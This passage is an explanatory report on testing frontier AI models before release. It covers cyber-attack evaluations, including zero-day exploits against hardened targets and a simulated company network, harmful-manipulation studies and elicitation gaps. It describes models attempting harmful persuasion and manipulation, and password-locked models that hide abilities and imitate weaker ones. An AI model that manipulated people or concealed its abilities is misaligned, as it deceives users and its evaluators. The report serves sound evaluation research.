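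| Time | Undisclosed | 41 hours in all for the browser, within 12 hours for the operating system |
| Internet | No public access | Web access |
| Effort | Undisclosed | A very high reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents |
| Hardened targets | No successes | Both broken into |

The targets may account for much of the difference. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. Irregular notes that a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past it. In OpenAI's test, Astra found a chain of flaws that did get past the sandbox. OpenAI has reasonably withheld the products' names and detailed configurations because some systems may still be unpatched. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's "hardened" and Irregular's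 "fully hardened" describe similar levels of protection.

Time and tools could also matter. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser exploit, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra could also search the web and divide the work among its helpers. Different tools can change a verdict even when the target stays the same. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm set the models to break into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap.

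The two verdicts on Astra are compatible because the tests measured different things. OpenAI tested whether Astra could break a hardened target at all, given plenty of time and help, and one success was enough to show that it could. FrontierCyber measures how often Astra succeeds across many targets under one set of conditions. The two tests differed in so many conditions that nobody can tell from these results which mattered most. To find out, a tester would have to keep the targets the same and change one condition at a time, for instance by giving Astra 41 hours on each Elite challenge.

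### Why OpenAI concluded "Critical"

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber either by exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack. OpenAI's summary of Astra's capabilities closely follows the wording of the zero-day criterion.

The expert-led tests are the most direct evidence. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but they couldn't give Astra ideas or steer its research, whereas in ordinary AI-assisted security research a person guides the model towards promising places and out of dead ends. The experts did redirect Astra once, after discovering that its first browser exploit had worked against a version lacking some of the usual protections. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Any attacker whose exploit failed on a normal browser would probably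 give the same instruction, so this barely weakens the result.

Astra also found zero-days in other tests. It used two in OpenAI's test of recently disclosed flaws. Sandbox Bench is a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally. Astra broke 10 of its targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days.

The argument for the Critical rating is weakest on the word "many", because the threshold's definition doesn't say how many hardened systems would be enough. OpenAI tried only two in its expert-led tests, and Astra completed attacks on both within two days. Most of the other targets were easier or less important, and Irregular's failures against fully hardened ones are a reason to doubt that Astra could break such systems routinely. Still, it would be surprising if the two OpenAI tried were the only ones it could break.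 The Critical rating is reasonable on this evidence, but a careful reader could also have called the result "probably Critical".

### The UK's simulated company

UK AISI has since tested the part of the threshold that concerns whole attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route for an attacker. The models' goal was to take control of the company's research systems, and they had to find their own route.

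GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical time and cost of a success:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

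News reports often led with a more dramatic number. The five hours in the headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, was the time for the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted this with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months went into building the range, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a human attacker could have broken in.

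Twelve successes out of 12 is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this particular network. If its true success rate were 75%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of succeeding all 12 times. But every run attacked the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how it would do against a different company.

Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-defended company in some important ways. It had automated security software, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded to them. A security team might have noticed an attack that lasted 15 hours and shut it down. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud systems or real users. This left less to search through but also fewer ways in, so the effect on difficulty is hard to judge.

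A misconfigured router also gave the models a head start by letting them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They still had no passwords, but UK AISI says that they effectively began as an attacker with an existing foothold would. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of getting that foothold. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, so that it can distinguish breaking in from moving around inside.

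UK AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, especially the part about devising and carrying out an entirely new attack. The results show that the models can plan and complete a long attack on a hardened network with very little instruction. But the setup error let the models skip the outer defences, so the results are weaker evidence about an attack that starts from outside. They also don't measure uplift, since no human attackers took part.

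According to the abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results don't reflect performance with the cyber safeguards that are on for the public. Such safeguards can make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked every attempt. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, whereas a determined attacker would try to get around the filters.

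### Mistakes can push a score up or down

The router error and the browser's missing protections each made a model look more capable than it had proved to be. In the browser test, the experts caught the problem and asked for another attempt, so the final result is sound. UK AISI published its result with a description of the router error, and readers have to adjust for it themselves.

Other mistakes make a model look less capable than it is. SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, came with an automatic grader that couldn't always trace an answer to the right flaw. OpenAI found that this artificially limited scores, so it added an AI agent to check the model's work more closely.

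A scoring rule that suits one purpose can be misleading for another. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag on 210 tasks but got credit for only 120, because on the other 90 it used a different flaw from the one it was given. The rule makes sense for measuring how well a model can exploit a particular flaw. But the lower number underestimates the danger, because a criminal can use any flaw that works.

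Wang and colleagues also found that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 15. According to its records, Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. A tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less skilled, when it may only have been less persistent.

### Why cyber tests wear out so quickly

OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High cyber ability, because models had saturated them. ExploitBench is also saturated, since Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, was almost saturated when OpenAI first included it in a system card. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

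UK AISI's ranges haven't stayed challenging for much longer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Zero Energy was meant to challenge models for much longer, but the two Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. Their success rates can no longer show which is better at attacking this network, although differences in time and cost still can.

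Part of the explanation is that models have improved very quickly. Another part is probably that a computer can check whether an attack worked. This makes cyber tests convenient, but it also lets developers train models on similar tasks by trial and reward, and models tend to improve at the kinds of tasks they are trained on. Biology has far fewer tasks that a computer can check so easily.

Testers can make a test last longer by using real software, which has many undiscovered flaws, so nobody has to invent a puzzle. But once a tester reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, the next model is tested on different software, and a lower score might only mean that the software has become safer. Irregular therefore ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber. To compare either of them fairly with a model released next year, Irregular would need to keep the old versions of the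 software, even though the new model's training data may describe some of their flaws.

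## How can harmful manipulation be tested before release?

Testers can't score manipulation automatically, as they can in cyber tests, because success means changing what a person believes or does, and people also change their minds for good reasons. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as manipulation before they can measure it.

### Manipulation and honest persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers people facts and reasons, and it works only if these hold up when people examine them. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot that uses accurate statistics to talk someone out of smoking is using rational persuasion, while one that invents a deadline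 to rush someone into an investment is manipulating them, even if the investment turns out well.

The investment example shows why Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, because it doesn't respect a person's right to think a decision through. It causes further harm only if it works and the person ends up worse off.

Testers can measure whether a model attempts manipulation when told to, or whether its attempts affect people. A test of attempts is mostly a safeguard evaluation, since testers hope the model will refuse. A test of effects is a capability evaluation. A model could do badly on one and well on the other, for instance by agreeing to every request but convincing nobody.

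### Will the model try?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures models' attempts to persuade, without human participants. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval tells a model to convince a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and an AI judge decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to incitement to mass murder. The test has no control group and doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs change.

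In the most useful comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for direct help with 100 seriously harmful acts, and it refused every time. When they told it to persuade someone else to commit those acts, it tried in 59 cases. A developer who had tested only the direct requests would have thought the safeguards were working.

Kowal and colleagues count attempts because a message that fails with one listener may succeed with another. Their AI judge agreed with the majority verdict of three researchers on 84% of a sample that included many unusual cases. But it couldn't reliably grade the strength of an attempt to persuade, and on a hundred-point scale it did no better than chance. The test therefore shows how often a model attempts to persuade, but very little about how well it persuades.

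The researchers disclosed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer models from all three made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it in fewer than 10% of the most harmful cases. Gemini 3 Pro reversed Google's improvement, attempting it in almost all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

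The result for Gemini 3 Pro also depended heavily on how long it was set to reason. The model tried in about 90% of cases at the low setting, but in only about 25% at the high setting. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings. A developer that tested Gemini only at the high setting would have greatly underestimated how often users on the low setting would encounter these attempts.

### Do people change their minds?

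In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to measure how conversations with AI models affect people's political opinions. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, at the start and again at the end. In between, most of them talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

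The most persuasive of the unmodified models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points on average compared with the control group. In one experiment, talking with GPT-4o moved people about 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If the other effects faded at the same rate, about four points of a ten-point shift would remain after a month.

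Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing them to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But with the instruction to focus on facts, only 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

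This makes it hard to tell from a persuasion score alone how much of the effect was manipulation. Presenting accurate evidence is rational persuasion, but presenting false evidence as true may not be. The false claims may have contributed little, though, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to push them towards one option using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked with the same model, which had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that also favoured one option.

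The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who had started out leaning the other way.

| Topic | Read one-sided cards | Talked with a model told not to deceive | Talked with a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The comparison with the cards combines the effect of manipulation with the effects of everything else a conversation offers, such as the chance to ask questions. Comparing the model told to manipulate with the model told not to deceive better shows what manipulation adds. On policy and investment, the instruction to manipulate made no statistically significant difference to how many people switched. On health it did, perhaps because the model told not to deceive was unusually dull on that subject. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful.

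The model also changed participants' beliefs more easily than what they did with their money. In the policy experiment, participants could donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. About 15% of those who talked with either version of the model donated, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger in the investment experiment, where 62% of the manipulation group staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of the card group. The researchers measured all of this in the same session, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

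The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its messages when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when told to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone. Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative messages but didn't clearly make it more persuasive, so a developer can't assume that a model that attempts more manipulation will have more effect.

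Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more often when the model disparaged another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts are also rough because an AI judge made them. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of mostly difficult ones.

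Neither experiment measures uplift for a propagandist, who could hire people to do the persuading. The relevant baseline would be a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than experts in written conversation. A model can also hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could provide uplift even if it were only as persuasive as a person.

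### What the experiments leave out

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group or handing over their savings. Akbulut and colleagues instead used invented funds, supplements and charities, put only a few dollars at stake, and explained the deception at the end. These tasks are proxies for the harmful ones, like the harmless virus in the Boston laboratory trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking that results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks before applying them to the harmful one. That would help, but nobody can check whether persuading people to give up a dollar predicts persuading them to join a violent movement.

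Paid volunteers also differ from the people a manipulator would target. They have agreed to have a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily spend so long discussing politics with a chatbot. The measured effects could therefore be larger than those of a real campaign. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't study companionship or mental health, where a model might have more influence over someone who is lonely or distressed. They also found that results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another.

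Even a good sample can miss a rare but serious effect. Suppose a model could recruit one in 10,000 people it talked to into a violent group. An experiment with 1,000 participants would have only about a 10% chance of including one such person. A campaign that talked to five million people would recruit about 500.

A test with too few participants can also miss more ordinary effects. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported no evidence that the new model was more effective at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing someone's position had more than doubled, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference wasn't statistically significant. They think the new model probably was more effective. That is a reasonable guess, though the evidence for it is weak, and the test was too imprecise to rule it out.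 Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They would let a developer claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size.

Persuasive skill may also matter less than reach. CSIS notes that a model can mass-produce propaganda, but political influence requires an audience. A television channel with mediocre scripts and ten million viewers could change more votes than a very persuasive chatbot that few people use. Reach depends mostly on who uses the model and what accounts or channels they control, so tests of the model can't measure it. Akbulut and colleagues also tested only conversations in which the model did the manipulating, not how well it could write material for people to spread, which is another obvious way to use it in an influence campaign.

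Testing on simulated people would avoid the ethical problem and cost much less, but there is little evidence that they respond as real people do. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of manipulative messages rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model that wasn't. They think this was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. If simulated participants can change a model's behaviour this much, developers shouldn't rely on them to predict how real people's beliefs will change.

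Simulations are more useful for measuring attempts. Kowal and colleagues repeated part of their test with different models playing the user and the judge. GPT-4o still usually made the attempt on the most harmful topics, at rates from 56% to 74% depending on which models filled those roles.

### Does manipulation belong among the catastrophic risks?

OpenAI tested for persuasion risk under its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it dropped the category. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

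OpenAI's revised risk framework covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Manipulation fits some of these criteria poorly, because a gradual change in public opinion is hard to measure and harder to trace to one model.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. He also rejected the approach of defending only against dangers a company can describe in detail. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

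Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company included it because such misuse could cause large-scale harm.

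The two positions have moved somewhat closer in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) described its threshold as "exploratory" in March. In April's version of its framework, it kept the threshold and added a lower Tracked Capability Level for weapons, but not for manipulation. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and it sets levels of ability for the other three risks but not for manipulation.

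OpenAI mainly argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand, especially against influence operations. This is persuasive where the danger comes from networks of fake accounts, which become visible only once someone is running them. But a company can monitor only the models it runs itself. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model with published weights and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. With this help, the small model was at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody can monitor private copies of such a model, so any testing has to come before the developer publishes it.

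The same result is a problem for Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which tracks harmful manipulation as a risk. Microsoft first screens models on general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, and examines a model more closely only if it does well. A small model trained to persuade could score too low on this screening to be examined further.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and Akbulut and colleagues read the Code of Practice as taking a similar approach. This standard limits the rules to cases that matter, but it is difficult to apply before release, when the harm hasn't happened and researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also test for attempts at manipulation.

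There is a strong case for testing whether models attempt manipulation, even if manipulation doesn't belong in the same risk category as biological weapons. Kowal and colleagues' test takes 10 to 30 minutes to run on a model, and it could have alerted Google to Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour before release. Ranking manipulation with biological weapons is harder to justify. OpenAI's governance framework counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses as severe harm, and nobody has shown how a ten-point change in political opinion would cause comparable harm. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without fitting that definition, so a threshold for manipulation may need a different measure of harm.

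## Why can a test understate what a model can do?

A tester may choose the right task and still record a lower score than a determined user could get from the same model. This shortfall is called an elicitation gap. The model may refuse to answer, or the tester may give it poor instructions, too few tools, too little time or too few attempts. Settings can change a measurement of ability just as much as they change how often a model attempts a harmful task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, attempted harmful persuasion far less often when Kowal and colleagues set it to reason for longer. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also train the model further, which the tester may not have tried.

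### One set of answers, three scores

Refusals are the easiest cause to spot because they are visible in the results. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test for biology has 60 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of them correctly. It lost credit on another 16 because it refused or gave a safe, partial answer. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score a panel of experts gets when the most common answer to each question is taken as the panel's answer. Astra scores 63% if the 16 count as wrong, which is below the threshold, and 86% if they are excluded, which is above it.

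| Treatment of the 16 withheld answers | Score | What someone relying on the score has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63.33% (38 of 60) | Astra knew none of them |
| Count them as correct | 90% (54 of 60) | Astra knew all of them |
| Leave them out | About 86% (38 of 44; author's arithmetic) | Astra would have done as well on them as on the others |

OpenAI publishes the first two scores and calls the second "refusal-adjusted". SecureBio leaves refusals out of its tests and calls the result "refusal-corrected". The names are similar, but the methods can give quite different results. Using SecureBio's method here also means treating the partial answers as refusals.

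Astra needed to answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused correctly to reach the 80% pass mark. Random guessing would have given it about four correct answers, for a total score of 70%. At its success rate on the other questions, it would have answered about 14 correctly. It would therefore probably have passed if it had answered them, unless they were much harder than the rest. They may have been somewhat harder, since a model is most likely to refuse the questions closest to weapons work, and those may also be the most obscure.

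The refusal-adjusted score is a reasonable precaution when a developer is judging one model, but a poor way to compare two, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than to greater ability in biology. SecureBio points out that the refusal-corrected score describes how well a model does on the questions it answers, not how much help a member of the public would get with the safeguards on.

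### What a helpful-only model adds

Testing a helpful-only version removes much of this guesswork, and it can score much higher than the ordinary version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, on long-form questions about biological threats. The ordinary version scored zero because it always refused. After further training to stop the refusals and improve its biology skills, the model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

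SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a result can depend heavily on which version the tester receives. With the external biology filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of getting past DNA suppliers' screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The railfree version, which never refused, scored 69.8%, but a tester who had only the updated version would have learned nothing from this test about the model's ability.

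The first version also sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which is hard to score. SecureBio notes that this help could still transfer to a harmful sequence, so counting the answer as a refusal would understate the danger.

Even a helpful-only version can understate what a model can do. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of small changes to a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two other prediction tests, of how viruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and of how bacterial viruses evolve (an error of 12.58 against 13.13). Differences this small may be due to chance, or the training that stops a model from refusing may make it slightly worse at something else. OpenAI reports the better of the two results, which is sensible because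 either version can show an ability that the other did not.

Even a perfectly willing model can only work with the instructions, tools and time it gets.

### Instructions and tools

Better tools and instructions greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results in Project Naptime, but a tester can't always tell when the instructions are the problem. One of the biology tests that OpenAI has retired gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this, because in real research nobody knows the number in advance. Both versions of Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time. Because Astra did worse than both its predecessor and random guessing, it may have misjudged what kind of answer was expected, in which case its score reveals little about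 its ability in biochemistry.

Giving a model more tools doesn't always help it. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser for a set of hacking challenges and trained it to use it. The model still didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had other causes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. In biology, by contrast, the browser accounted for a good part of the improvement.

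The most realistic tools can also make a test dangerous. According to OpenAI, UK AISI left internet access on during some cyber tests so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters to measure underlying ability. OpenAI lists those tests among the security incidents involving its models. A tester who cuts off the internet to prevent such incidents may get a lower score, and can't measure the difference without running the riskier test.

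### How long the model can work

Testers usually limit how much work a model can do on each task, often by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These limits used to matter little, because a model that hadn't solved a task fairly quickly tended to lose track of what it was doing. That changed with the models released around November 2025. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. The models could solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The average run at the higher limit cost only about $10.

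A test capped at 50 million tokens can still understate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten models' results on 71 isolated hacking challenges, with five runs per task. All ten models were still improving when they reached that cap. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it couldn't get any further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

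In the study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added four points, going from 25 million to 50 million would also add about four, but would take ten times as many extra tokens. This makes it expensive to find where the improvement stops, and it means a low score at a small budget can be very misleading. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

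A small token budget hides the most serious abilities first, because long tasks need the most tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. On narrow cyber tasks, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

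Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a small budget can hide progress. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when UK AISI estimated it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A small budget may also understate the gap between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the leading closed models. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to five months earlier, but it gave every model only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The real gap is wider if the closed models make better use of extra tokens.

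Larger token budgets help much less on some other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for a set of difficult medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained only 0.3 points on average. On advanced mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million added almost 12 points. UK AISI thinks that extra work helps most when a model can check its own results, for instance by running a program to see if it works. A model answering a question about a failed experiment can't run the experiment again. Longer runs would therefore probably raise scores less on the biology question tests than on the cyber tests, though neither study included biology.

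### More than one attempt

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 60. A tester who allows only one attempt would record a failure 95% of the time.

Whether the extra attempts help an attacker depends partly on whether anyone would notice the failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public source code for flaws on their own computer could fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably couldn't.

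The attacker also has to recognise a success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, but a beginner with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller figure may overstate the gain, because the researchers gave full credit if any answer was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of their tests. On the medical questions, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

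Irregular suggests judging repeated attempts by what a success would cost an attacker on average, which is the total cost of all the attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, so many attackers could afford a working attack despite the low success rate.

### Further training

Further training can bring out abilities that instructions alone don't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities in models by training them to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough, but the results were less dependable when the researchers had no good examples. This is worrying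 because people may not be able to write good examples of a task that a model does better than any person.

Hofstätter and colleagues made the abilities harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Better prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only further training did on a coding task. The researchers in both studies could check whether they had recovered everything because they had hidden the ability themselves, but a developer testing a new model can't check its results this way.

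Anyone with enough skill and money can train an open-weight model further, so a misuse evaluation has to treat that training as part of the threat. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to produce the most dangerous version of it they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

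The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on the tacit-knowledge test but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, and it did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The cyber version barely improved. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold in both subjects, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

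This is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary version would have been, but it isn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real zero-days, and that their tools were simple. A well-funded attacker with better data might have got further. On the other hand, the researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, because they compared their specially trained model with other open-weight models that hadn't had the same training.

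The researchers point out another weakness in comparing each new model with those already available. Each release in a series could add very little, yet together they could eventually make a highly dangerous model available to everyone. A reassuring result for gpt-oss also doesn't carry over to later models. By 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

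### How much effort is realistic?

A tester can also try too hard. If a developer's best engineers spend months on a model, with unlimited computing power and a version that never refuses, they may get results that no real attacker could. Treating those results as the risk to the public would produce a false positive, which would harm defenders and biologists.

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that a tester checking for misuse only has to draw out as much ability as a human attacker could. A tester worried about a model acting on its own, they say, has no human attacker to compare against and would have to get close to the model's true limit, including any ability it was deliberately hiding. They don't think anyone currently knows how to show that a test has done this.

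The token budgets in the cyber studies are realistic for attackers, so the objection that elicitation can go too far has little force against them. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even someone with little money could afford some of these runs. UK AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. An attacker using a closed model would still have to get past its safeguards, which is a reason to test the safeguards separately rather than to give the model a smaller token budget in a capability evaluation.

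The objection is stronger when the extra performance comes from the tester's expertise. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often got worse results with a model than the model got alone. A biology score that experts have worked hard to raise may therefore be a fair estimate of what a trained team could do with a model, but overstate how much the model would help the beginner described in OpenAI's High threshold.

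McFadyen and colleagues suggest measuring performance across a wide range of budgets, because results at small budgets help show what attackers with few resources could do, and results at large budgets what those with many could do. Testers still have to decide which attackers to worry about, but this keeps them from doing so by accident when they choose a token limit. The answer can also change after the test, because as computing gets cheaper, a criminal gang may be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford this year, while the model is still in use.

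## Why can a test miss harmful uses that appear after release?

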